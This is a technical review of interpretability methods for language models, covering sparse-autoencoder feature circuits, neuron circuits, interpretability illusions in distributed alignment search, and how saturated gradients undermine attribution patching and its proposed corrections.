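Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE features to explain how models match verbs to subjects. One example pairs the clean prompt "The teacher" with "The teachers", and the metric is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". They treat each SAE feature at each token position, and each error term, as a component. They estimate each component's patching effect from gradients and keep the components whose effect exceeds a threshold. They estimate the effects of the connections in a similar way and apply a second threshold. Someone then labels the remaining features based on the text that activates them or the words they promote.

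They measured faithfulness as

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the average metric when every component outside the circuit is set to its average activation, $m(M)$ is the full model's average metric, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the average metric when all components are set to their average activations. A circuit that does nothing scores 0 and one that matches the model scores 1.

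In Pythia-70M, about 100 feature nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half. In Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, the figures were about 500 and 50,000. Marks and colleagues tested the circuits on prompts they had not used to find them. They left out the first third of each circuit because early layers mostly process specific words, and the test prompts contained different words.

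Comparing circuits by node count favors the SAEs, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because an error term counts as one node but is a whole vector that can carry anything the SAE missed. When they removed the error terms for the residual stream, the circuits performed much worse and could no longer reach the original score at any size. Removing the error terms for attention and the MLPs reduced performance less.

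The test in the opposite direction is more convincing. Ablating a few nodes from the feature circuits left the model unable to do the task, even with every error term in place. Getting the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. Those few features were evidently necessary for the task, whatever the error terms carry. Crowdworkers also rated the Pythia features significantly more interpretable than neurons.

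Circuits small enough for a person to read are less complete. To keep labelling manageable, Marks and colleagues chose a small circuit for sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees", where the verb has to agree with "girl" across a relative clause. The Pythia circuit had 86 nodes and the Gemma circuit 223, and each had a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning that it recovered only about a fifth of the behaviour. The features in these circuits give a sensible account of agreement. Some detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and help carry that information to its last word. Gemma also has features that stay active until the end of a noun phrase and track its number.

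### Do SAE features match the variables a model uses?

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) compares interpretability methods on shared tasks. Its first author also co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*. One part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a causal variable, an intermediate value in a simple algorithm that the model is supposed to follow.

For example, adding 12 and 9 requires carrying a 1, while adding 12 and 5 doesn't. Suppose an analyst claims that a certain feature stores the carry. Replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should make the model output 11 instead of 21, because the last digit stays the same but the tens digit loses the carried 1. If the model outputs anything else, the claim fails.

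Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, ran tests of this kind on tasks that included arithmetic, IOI and multiple-choice questions. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best. It uses gradient descent to find directions whose replacement has the effect that the algorithm predicts, so its training objective closely resembles the test and its success is unsurprising. SAE features did no better than the standard dimensions of the hidden vectors, which is more damaging because SAEs are supposed to improve on those dimensions.

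Marks and colleagues argue that methods such as DAS need a hypothesis about what to look for, but researchers often can't anticipate how a model does something surprising. SAEs need no such hypothesis, and a benchmark of known variables doesn't test this advantage. The argument still applies, and I think it's a fair defence of SAEs as a way to find candidates, but it doesn't explain why they fail to help when the answer is known. A variable might be spread over several features or lie partly in the error term, and an analyst looking at one feature would then miss it.

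Feature splitting makes the first possibility more likely. A small dictionary might have one item for numbers, while a larger one has separate items for prices, dates and phone numbers. Neither is wrong, but the number of nodes in the circuit then depends on dictionary size. Absorption is more misleading. If the dictionary has an item for numbers and another for dates, activating both on a date incurs a larger penalty than activating one. Training can therefore stop the number item from activating on dates, and its label will have unlisted exceptions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that splitting and absorption make the learned features polysemantic again.

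SAE features also may not come from what the model learned. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and Gong and colleagues cite this work in noting that SAE features can be partly arbitrary. A random network has learned nothing from text, so any structure an SAE finds there must come from the text, the network's architecture or the SAE's training. A feature with a convincing label therefore still needs a causal test in the trained model, such as the ablations by Marks and colleagues.

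### Going back to neurons

The comparison between 100 features and 1,500 neurons also depends on the definition of a neuron. Marks and colleagues call any single dimension of a hidden vector a neuron, whether or not an activation function acts on it. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons used the dimensions of the MLP's output, and they instead use the activations between the MLP's two weight matrices, which are neurons in the usual sense.

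The pressure to align features with neurons applies to the MLP's hidden activations, but the second weight matrix then mixes these together. A single active neuron generally changes every dimension of the MLP's output, so a circuit built from output dimensions may need thousands of nodes to describe that neuron's effect.

Arora and colleagues repeated the four verb-agreement tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs of prompts to find each circuit and 40 others to test it. Circuits of true neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output dimensions, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Scoring the neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients closed the remaining gap. RelP computes the gradient after treating the model's nonlinear steps as linear. With this method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them left almost none of the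 behaviour. Results for two Gemma models supported the same conclusion.

Neuron circuits also have no error term, because the neurons are the model's own parts. Analysts can follow the same neurons through training without fitting a new dictionary at each stage.

Arora and colleagues also applied the method to a two-step task, finding a city's state and then naming that state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and changed the model's answer by altering those neurons' activations. An earlier study had traced the same task with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers.

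These results answer the objection that neuron circuits are too large to study, but they don't solve the problem with the 25 links, because a small circuit can still consist of polysemantic neurons. If 200 neurons determine whether Llama writes "is" or "are" after "The parents", each may do several other things in other text. An analyst can describe what a neuron does in this task, but treating that description as a general label would repeat the mistake made with neuron A. SAE features may have an advantage here because they are meant to keep the same meaning across tasks, but splitting and absorption make this less certain than one might assume from a short label.

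Olah and colleagues' other suggestion was to train a network without the problem, and OpenAI has tried this. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers whose weights are mostly zero, aiming to give them simpler units and sparse circuits. A neuron with only a few connections has fewer meanings to untangle. The main limitation is that an analyst can't explain GPT-2 small by training a different model, which may do the same task in another way.

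### When a direction works for the wrong reason

DAS avoids choosing between neurons and a dictionary, because it can search for any direction in a vector of activations. Patching along a single direction changes only part of the vector. If $v$ has length 1, $h$ is the activation in the run under study and $h'$ is the activation from the other prompt, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big(v \cdot h' - v \cdot h\big)\, v$$

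Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can produce the right change in output without acting on anything the model normally uses. They called this an interpretability illusion.

Their smallest example has three hidden units. The network takes a number $x$ and computes

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

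so the output $y$ equals the input. The signal passes through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ varies with the input, but nothing reads it, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The unit $h_2$ is dormant: it could change the output, but it is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in activations from an input of 5. Patching $h_3$ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, which is $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, also gives an output of 5. The two inputs differ in $h_1$, and this patch spreads the difference equally over $h_1$ and $h_2$, so the activations become (3, 2, 1). The output changes as if the input had been replaced, but $h_3$ keeps its old value and the change comes through $h_2$, which is 0 for both inputs. Patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ separately has no effect.

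In GPT-2 small, the second matrix of each MLP maps 3,072 neurons to 768 output dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space, called the matrix's nullspace, have no effect on the output. A search that rewards only the final answer can combine a direction in this nullspace, which distinguishes the prompts, with a dormant direction that could change the answer.

Makelov and colleagues found this in the IOI task. They looked for a direction that represents whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. In the circuit Wang and colleagues described, this information travels from S-Inhibition Heads to Name Mover Heads and bypasses the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless ran DAS on that MLP's neurons, as well as on the residual stream after layer 8. They measured the percentage of the logit difference that each patch removed. A value above 100%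 means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Taking out the part of that direction that could not affect the output eliminated most of this effect. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test, which suggests that DAS can find a real variable when applied in the right place.

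The conference version of the paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) also reports a control that I find more persuasive than the table. They replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. A random MLP can't have learned where the repeated name was, so finding such a direction is weak evidence of what the trained MLP learned.

They expect the problem to be common, since it requires only an unused MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP's input contains the information being communicated, so its neurons will usually reflect that information, and its second matrix can usually write in whatever direction the later component reads.

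The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction in an MLP along which patching would make the model give one landmark's location for the other. This often worked, although patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. They also proved that each patch along such a direction corresponds to a small permanent edit of the MLP's second matrix. This could explain why Hase and colleagues had earlier found that facts can be edited in layers that don't seem to store them.

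### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the effects as discoveries about how networks represent information across many units. Geiger, who helped develop DAS, also co-authored the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

Wu and colleagues' main objection is that the test for the illusion can reject a direction that everyone accepts. In the toy network, that direction is $h_3$, or (0, 0, 1). Removing its nullspace part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched with this vector, going from an input of 1 to an input of 5, the output rose only to 1.8, so $h_3$ counts as an illusion under the test.

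That result depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. A patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length gives an output of 5, so the effect no longer shrinks. Rescaling therefore removes Wu and colleagues' objection, which they expected it to strengthen. But the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5. The toy network has only one output number, so only one direction in its hidden layer affects the output, and removing the nullspace part of either candidate leaves that direction. The test can't distinguish the two candidates here, so Wu and colleagues are right to doubt it in this example, though for a different reason. In GPT-2 small, the MLP writes to 768 dimensions, and the test can give different results for different directions.

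Makelov and colleagues had themselves called the distinction in the toy network artificial, because rotating the axes of its hidden layer makes the illusory direction take over the role of $h_3$. They reply that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

Wu and colleagues also consider the IOI evidence weak. The patch along the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. They add that measuring the percentage reduction in logit difference can exaggerate a tiny change. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the reduction is about 50%. But the model's usual logit difference is about 3.5, so losing almost half of it isn't a tiny change. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often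 contribute to one signal, and that three components with effects of this size would together change the prediction.

The objection to the facts experiment is stronger. Each direction came from a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues argue that DAS should be trained on many examples and tested on new ones. Otherwise, the search may only learn to return the answer it saw. The conference version partly supports this, since it reports that the illusion seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. The objection doesn't refute the IOI result, which Makelov and colleagues measured on held-out prompts.

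Wu and colleagues confirmed the contrast between locations when they ran DAS on IOI. Intervening on the residual stream after layer 8 flipped about 70% of predictions, compared with about 4% for that layer's MLP neurons. Intervening on any single attention head in the layer flipped 0%, but intervening on the combined output of the attention module flipped about 48%. An analyst who tested one head at a time would have missed this effect, so a direction across several heads can be a better unit of analysis than any single head.

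Both groups therefore accept DAS as useful but want more evidence than a changed answer. Makelov and colleagues recommend applying it to the residual stream, since no signal from an earlier layer can bypass it, and then checking which components write to the direction and which read from it. In IOI, they found that the S-Inhibition Heads write to the direction, as expected from the known circuit.

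## How can a gradient be near zero at a component that matters?

Attribution patching predicts the effect of a large change from the slope at the starting point. If that slope is close to zero, the method can miss an important component, such as a head with almost all its attention on one name. Researchers call a function saturated where its slope is close to zero.

### An estimate from a single slope

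Consider the metric $m$ as a function of one component's activation, with later layers free to respond to any change. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates this function by its tangent at the clean activation, so the estimated effect is the change in the activation times the slope:

$$\hat I(c) = \big(c(x_{\text{corrupted}}) - c(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^\top \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial c}\right|_{x_{\text{clean}}}$$

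Here $\hat I(c)$ estimates $I(c)$, the effect that activation patching would measure. When the activation is a vector, the formula multiplies the change in each entry by that entry's slope and adds the products.

The two forward passes supply the activations, and the backward pass computes every component's slope, so the compute required hardly depends on how many components the analyst scores. Nanda introduced the method to circuit analysis in *Attribution Patching* and estimated that it would reduce compute 30,000-fold for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

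The exact effect of a patch equals the change in the activation times the average slope along the straight path between its original and patched values. Attribution patching instead uses the slope at the start of the path, and its errors come from the difference between these two slopes.

The same method can score connections between components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) estimates the effect of changing what component $u$ sends to a later component $v$ by multiplying the change in $u$'s output by the gradient with respect to $v$'s input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections between its heads and MLPs, so patching each one separately is slow even in a small model.

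Papers differ on which prompt they use to compute the gradient. Nanda used the corrupted prompt and estimated the effect of inserting clean activations. Kramár and colleagues used the clean prompt and estimated the effect of inserting corrupted activations. Hanna and colleagues did the same, as did Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. If the metric were linear in the activations, the two choices would give scores of equal size and opposite sign. In a saturated network, one choice can give a component a large score while the other gives it a score near zero.

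### A saturated attention weight

Suppose a patch changes the key at one position and nothing else. Only one of the head's scores changes for a given query, and the softmax then reduces to a sigmoid. If $u$ is that position's score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other scores, the attention weight and its slope are

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}, \qquad \frac{ds}{du} = s(1-s)$$

The slope is greatest at a weight of 0.5, where it is 0.25, and it approaches zero as the weight nears 0 or 1.

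If $u$ is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.878. The slope at 6 is 0.0025, and multiplying it by the change in $u$, −8, gives a prediction of −0.020, which is about 45 times too small. The slope at −2 is 0.105, which gives a prediction of −0.840, about 4% too small. The gradient from the corrupted run therefore gives a good estimate, but the gradient from the clean run produces a false negative, meaning a component that matters but receives a low score.

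Other starting points produce different errors:

| Change in $u$ | Actual change in weight | Change predicted from the starting slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to −2 | −0.878 | −0.020 |
| −2 to 6 | +0.878 | +0.840 |
| 6 to −6 | −0.995 | −0.030 |
| −0.85 to 0.85 | +0.401 | +0.357 |
| 0 to 8 | +0.500 | +2.000 |

Taking the gradient from the other run doesn't help when the score moves from 6 to −6, because the sigmoid is flat at both ends. It can also introduce false negatives among heads that are saturated only on the corrupted prompt. Reversing the patch, by inserting a clean activation into the corrupted run, tests whether the component is enough to restore the answer rather than whether the model needs it. Kramár and colleagues found that even their improved version of the method did notably worse on IOI with the patch reversed, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

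In the table's last row, the predicted increase is four times too large, and it is impossible because a weight can't exceed 1. Nanda considered such overestimates fairly harmless, since checking the highest scores exposes them. Syed and colleagues found many of them in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. Attribution scores and measured effects had an $R^2$ of only 0.27, and the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. Yet on two of three tasks, their method matched the circuits that researchers had found by hand better than an automated search based on activation patching did. A rough score can evidently separate most of a known circuit from the rest of the model, but this comparison would be unlikely to reveal an important component that both the score and the earlier researchers missed.

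ReLU neurons can saturate too. Suppose a neuron's input is −1 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one, so its output changes from 0 to 2. If the analyst treats the input as the component, the score is zero because the ReLU's slope at −1 is zero. If the analyst treats the output as the component, the score is 2 times the slope of the metric with respect to that output, which may be large. Activation patching gives the same result either way. Kramár and colleagues used neuron outputs for this reason, but when an earlier component acts through the neuron's input, its gradient along that path is still zero.

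### False negatives in Pythia-12B

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues tested whether saturation causes false negatives in practice. In one experiment, they gave Pythia-12B a prompt that named the city Barcelona and left the country blank, and a corrupted version that named Beijing. The metric was the negative log probability of "Spain". They patched the query, key, value and output of every attention head at every token position, one at a time, and ranked these components by the size of their measured effects. They compared this ranking with the one from attribution patching.

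Many components with large effects had low attribution ranks, and these false negatives were concentrated among queries and keys. The researchers recorded how much each query or key patch changed the head's attention weights. Many of the false negatives had caused large changes, as expected if the weights had started in a flat region of the softmax. When the researchers recomputed the softmax exactly and used the gradient only for the rest of the model, most of the false negatives disappeared. This is much stronger evidence for saturation than the concentration among queries and keys, which could have been hard to score for some other reason.

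Nanda had earlier reported that attribution patching approximated queries and keys well in GPT-2 small on IOI. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the models, prompts and patch direction all differed. A scatter plot can also show good overall agreement when the estimate is badly wrong for a few important heads.

Kramár and colleagues still found attribution patching more efficient than the other ways they tried to speed up activation patching. It did only somewhat worse on two unrelated passages of text than on carefully matched prompts. But they studied only Pythia models and a small number of prompt pairs. They also compared ranks, so their results don't establish how accurate the scores themselves are.

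### Two positions with the same information

A gradient can also vanish when the attention weight is at its most sensitive. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, describe a head that divides its attention among three positions with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The values at these positions are 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is

$$o = 0.5\cdot 1 + 0.5\cdot 1 + 0\cdot 0 = 1$$

Raising the score $a_j$ of one position increases its weight and takes weight from the others in proportion to what they have. Differentiating the softmax gives

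$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial a_j} = s_j\,(v_j - o)$$

where $s_j$ is the position's weight and $v_j$ its value. A score therefore affects the output only to the extent that the value at its position differs from what the head already outputs. For each of the first two positions, the gradient is $0.5 \times (1 - 1)$, which is zero. For the third it is $0 \times (0 - 1)$, also zero.

Activation patching has the same difficulty. If a patch lowers the first score until its weight disappears, the weights become 0, 1 and 0, and the output is still 1. The same happens if the patch lowers only the second score. Lowering both moves all the attention to the third position, and the output falls to 0. Attribution patching therefore correctly predicts the effect of patching either score alone, so checking its scores with activation patching wouldn't reveal a problem. Earlier components that affect only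 one of the two keys will also look unimportant.

A query patch is different because one query determines all the head's scores at that position. If the corrupted query moves attention from the first two positions to the third, activation patching measures the full drop from 1 to 0. But attribution patching misses this drop, because the gradient with respect to the query combines the three score gradients, which are all zero. The first two positions have a combined weight of 1, which is saturated even though neither individual weight is.

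Nanda argued that attribution patching mostly fails in the same contexts as activation patching. The two keys are a good example, but the query and the single saturated weight in Pythia-12B are not.

Patching in the other direction can reveal the redundancy. Suppose the first two scores are each 6 below the third on the corrupted prompt and 6 above it on the clean one. Inserting just one of the two clean scores into the corrupted run raises the output from 0.005 to 0.998, so activation patching now shows that either score is enough. The gradient still underestimates the effect, predicting a rise of only 0.03, because the first two weights are close to zero on the corrupted prompt.

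Edin and colleagues looked for this redundancy in LLaMA-3.2 1B, a small language model, using a dataset of claims to fact-check. They selected cases in which a head drew significant contributions from several positions. In these cases, removing the two largest attention scores at once consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately. They report similar results for other models and datasets. They estimated each effect at the head itself, to exclude compensation by later components, so the result doesn't show how much the model's answer would have changed. It also doesn't show how common the problem is among all heads, because they selected heads that read from several positions.

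A zero is correct here if the analyst wants to know whether changing one score alone would change the output. Edin and colleagues think an attribution method should instead identify which components contribute to the output as it stands. They borrow an example from Judea Pearl, a researcher on causality, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner at once and either shot alone would have killed him. Both soldiers are responsible, although removing just one shot would not have saved him.

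They don't extend this to components that start contributing only after something else fails, which would exclude the Backup Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit. This distinction seems sensible for explaining an ordinary run of the model, but an analyst predicting what happens after an edit would also need to know about the backups.

### Effects that cancel

Kramár and colleagues found a second class of false negatives, which arises when a component affects the metric by several routes. It can write directly to the logits while also changing what later layers write. The total effect is the sum

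$$I(c) = I_{\text{direct}}(c) + I_{\text{indirect}}(c)$$

and the gradient adds up the slopes along the same routes. Suppose the direct effect is 2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, so the total is 0.2. If the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but puts the indirect effect at −2.0, an error of 11%, the two estimates cancel and the score is zero. No part of the network needs to be saturated for this to happen, only slightly curved.

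The ratio of the size of a component's direct effect to the size of its total effect measures how exposed it is to this kind of error. In the example, this ratio is 10. For the same city prompt, Kramár and colleagues corrected false negatives by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, and they examined the three neurons with the largest corrections. These neurons had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, while the median among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The first two fit the explanation well. The third had no direct effect to cancel, so something else must have caused its low score, perhaps two indirect routes with opposite effects.

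Such near-cancellations tend to depend on the particular prompt, so averaging over many pairs reduces the problem. But averaging can also cause cancellation if a component raises the metric on half the prompts and lowers it on the other half. Kramár and colleagues avoided this by taking the absolute value of each estimate before averaging.

### Normalisation and flat metrics

Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each attention module and MLP reads it, so that its length stays roughly constant. This can make the gradient vanish when a patch replaces a large part of the stream. In a simplified case with two dimensions, the network divides the vector $(x, y)$ by its length, and the metric is the first entry of the result:

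$$m = \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2+y^2}}$$

At $(1, 0)$, the metric is 1 and both its slopes are zero. Increasing $x$ lengthens the vector, but the division cancels the change, and a tiny change in $y$ has almost no effect on the first entry. However, patching in $(0, 1)$ lowers the metric from 1 to 0.

A single head usually writes only a small part of the residual stream, mostly at right angles to the rest, so normalisation adds little error to its attribution patching estimate. Nanda expected estimates for patches to the whole stream to be almost perfect near the last layer of GPT-2 small, where little computation remains, but they were poor, and he attributed this to normalisation. Estimates for the first MLP were also poor. In IOI, attribution patching is therefore better suited to scoring heads than to scoring the whole stream.

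The metric can also be flat. Some researchers score circuits with the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here the model's predictions before and after a patch. It works for any task because nobody has to specify a right and a wrong answer, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that researchers often use it to judge the finished circuit too. Before any patch, the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is zero. That is its minimum, so the gradient there is zero for every component. Syed and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues both point out that ordinary attribution patching can't use this metric.

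Using log probability as the metric causes a milder version of the problem. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.999 and almost all the rest to one alternative, the slope of the log probability with respect to the logit difference is 0.001. A patch that lowers the difference by 10 changes the log probability by −3.14, but the gradient estimate is −0.01. If the metric is the logit difference, the step from logits to metric is linear and adds no error.

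However, this small slope multiplies the score of every component on that prompt. It shrinks the scores without changing their order, which may be why Kramár and colleagues saw little difference between metrics when they compared rankings on IOI. The slope affects averages over prompts more seriously, because the prompts on which the model is most confident count least.

### Gradients at the end of training

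A result from May 2026 suggests that attribution patching could be misleading on fully trained models. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters to track nested brackets of three types. He replaced each of ten components with its average activation, measured the change in the loss, and compared it with the change predicted from the gradient. Over five training runs, the correlations between predicted and measured effects were −0.218, −0.194, −0.632, 0.110 and 0.585. The three negative correlations mean that, in those models, components with larger predicted effects tended to have smaller measured ones. In Pythia-70M, the correlation over six layers was 0.05, and the predictions were 10 to 100 times too small.

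The evidence for a negative relationship is weak. With ten components, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only one of the five does, barely. The five correlations average −0.07. Four of the models also reused the first one's input and output weights, so the runs weren't fully independent. A more cautious reading is that the gradient carried almost no information about which components mattered.

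McCann attributes this to training stopping near a minimum of the loss, where gradients are small and noisy. There is good reason to expect this in his setting, because shrinking a component's output slightly on every input has the same effect as shrinking its output weights. At a minimum of the loss, no small change to the weights affects the average loss to first order, so the gradient must predict almost no effect from shrinking the component, however much the model depends on it. The same applies to adding a constant to the output, if the component has a bias that training could have adjusted. Replacing a component with its average combines these two changes.

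This argument applies only when the metric is the training loss, averaged over data like the training data, and positive and negative estimates can cancel. Circuit studies usually don't meet these conditions. For example, training doesn't minimise the logit difference on IOI prompts, so the gradient of that metric need not vanish when training ends. Kramár and colleagues did use a loss, but they measured it on individual prompt pairs and took absolute values. They found that attribution patching gave useful rankings in trained Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. McCann also reports correlations only for trained models. He expects the approximation to be accurate at the start of training, but he doesn't measure whether it gets worse later.

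## How well do the corrections for saturated gradients work?

Attribution patching is inaccurate when the slope at a component's starting activation differs greatly from the slope along the rest of the path. One attention weight from the previous section provides a test of the proposed corrections. When its score drops from 6 to −2, the weight falls by 0.878, but the starting slope predicts a fall of only 0.020.

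### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues turned their diagnosis into a method called AtP\*, which adds two steps to attribution patching. The first applies to queries and keys. For a query $q$, the analyst combines the corrupted run's query with the clean run's keys and computes the resulting attention weights exactly. The gradient is needed only from the weights onwards:

$$\hat I(q) = \big(s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{clean}}\big)^\top \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial s}\right|_{x_{\text{clean}}}$$

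With the correction, the change in weight in the test case is exactly −0.878, and any remaining error comes from later layers. The compute needed for a naive calculation for the keys grows with the cube of the prompt length, but Kramár and colleagues found a method for which it grows with the square. Correcting every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes.

The same step partly corrects the estimate for the head with two redundant positions, whose weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and whose values are 1, 1 and 0. If a corrupted query moves all the attention to the third position, the weights change by −0.5, −0.5 and 1. Multiplying these changes by the values and adding the results gives −1, which is the true effect. But if a patch lowers only one key's score, AtP\* estimates no effect, just as activation patching does, so it doesn't reveal that the two keys are redundant.

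The second step, GradDrop, deals with effects that cancel. It blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, estimates the effect again, and combines the absolute values over all $L$ layers:

$$\hat c(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_\ell(n)\big|$$

Suppose a component in a 12-layer model has an estimated direct effect of 2.0 and an estimated indirect effect of −2.0, all of it through layer 8. Ordinary attribution patching gives the component a score of zero because the two effects cancel. Blocking layer 8 leaves 2.0, blocking the component's own layer removes both effects, and blocking any other layer still gives zero. GradDrop's combined score is therefore 2.0/11, or 0.18. In a 24-layer model, the same component would score 0.09. GradDrop raises the component from the bottom of the ranking, but its score is a poor measure of the size of the effect.

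GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each layer, or about half as many if the analyst reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues recommend both GradDrop and the softmax step for a single prompt pair. They recommend only the softmax step for attention components averaged over many prompts, since averaging already reduces cancellation. They consider plain attribution patching good enough for neuron outputs averaged over many prompts.

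### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients replaces the starting slope with an average of slopes at $S$ points between the clean activation $c$ and the corrupted activation $c'$:

$$\hat I_{\text{IG}}(c) = (c'-c)^\top\,\frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial c}\right|_{c+\alpha_k(c'-c)}$$

where the fractions $\alpha_k$ set the positions of the points. In the test case, four equal steps have their midpoints at scores of 5, 3, 1 and −1. The average slope there is 0.111, and multiplying by 8 predicts a fall of 0.890, only 1.3% too large.

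A prediction based on only a few points can still be misleading. The prediction is 0.840 with one midpoint and 1.071 with two, which is less accurate. With four points, it is 0.955 if they are placed at the ends of the steps instead of the middles, and 0.750 if they are placed at the beginnings.

If only one component moves along the path, the estimate approaches the activation patching result as the number of points grows. But every component then needs its own path. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) count 10,240 backward passes per prompt for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B with ten points each, and estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task.

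Hanna and colleagues avoided this extra computation with EAP-IG, which combines integrated gradients with edge attribution patching (EAP), the version of attribution patching that scores connections. EAP-IG moves all parts of the model along the path together, so the number of passes depends only on the number of points on the path. One variant interpolates the input embeddings and recomputes the later activations from them, while another interpolates the activations directly.

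However, a joint path measures something different from the effect of patching one component alone. Suppose the metric is $1-(1-a)(1-b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two components, both equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Either component can keep the metric at 1, so patching one alone has no effect. Along the joint path, the slope for $a$ is $1-b$, which averages 0.5, so each component receives a score of −0.5.

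If the metric is $ab$, both components are necessary, and patching either one lowers the metric by 1. Each component again scores −0.5 along the joint path. In both cases, the scores add up to the effect of patching everything, so EAP-IG can find redundant components that activation patching misses. The two methods can disagree without either being wrong.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, object that a straight path passes through flat regions. For one connection in the IOI task, the gradient stayed near zero over the first and last fifths of the path. Their method instead builds the path from fixed-length steps, each in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output towards the output produced by the corrupted activation.

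But the path should contribute almost nothing to the total where the function barely changes, so a flat stretch isn't an error in itself. The danger is having too few points to measure the steep part properly, though concentrating the points there makes the estimate too large. Sampling the test case only at scores of 1, 0 and −1 would predict a fall of 1.715, about twice the true one.

EAP-GP could make this kind of error because it multiplies a plain average of the gradients by the straight-line difference between the two activations. An exact integral over a curved path would weight each gradient by the path's movement at that point. Because EAP-GP takes fixed-length steps, its path also may not end at the corrupted activation.

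A biased score can still rank connections well, and Zhang and colleagues tested the ranking. On six tasks with GPT-2 models, they report circuits up to 17.7% more faithful than those from earlier gradient methods at the same sparsity. That is the largest gain on any one dataset, so the typical gain is smaller. Their circuits agreed with those researchers had found by hand about as well as the earlier methods' circuits did, or better.

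*Beyond Patching* averages over several paraphrases of each prompt. It computes gradients with respect to the model's weights on each paraphrase, then looks for directions that the gradients share. The method needs no corrupted prompt, and on 12 tasks in two small models its circuits did about as well as those from the EAP family, or better. But paraphrases don't form a path out of a saturated region, so if a head is saturated on every paraphrase, averaging can't restore the missing gradient. The method also represents each head only by its value and output weights, so it doesn't score the queries and keys, where saturation caused the most trouble in Pythia-12B.

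### Changing the rules for the backward pass

Edin and colleagues wanted to credit both keys in the redundant head. Their method, GIM, leaves the forward pass alone and changes three rules in the backward pass:

- It recomputes the softmax at temperature 2, which means halving the scores first and so evening out the weights.
- It treats the scale used in normalisation as a constant.
- It halves the gradient where the model multiplies two varying quantities, such as a query and a key, so that they share the credit.

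Suppose the scores of the two redundant positions are each 6 above the third. At the usual temperature, the gradient of the head's output with respect to either score is 0.0006. At temperature 2, it rises to 0.012, or to 0.006 if the derivative keeps the factor of one half from the temperature. Both values are at least nine times larger than the original gradient but still small. The predicted drop in output from lowering one score by 12 is at most 0.14, whereas lowering both by 12 actually reduces the output by 0.99.

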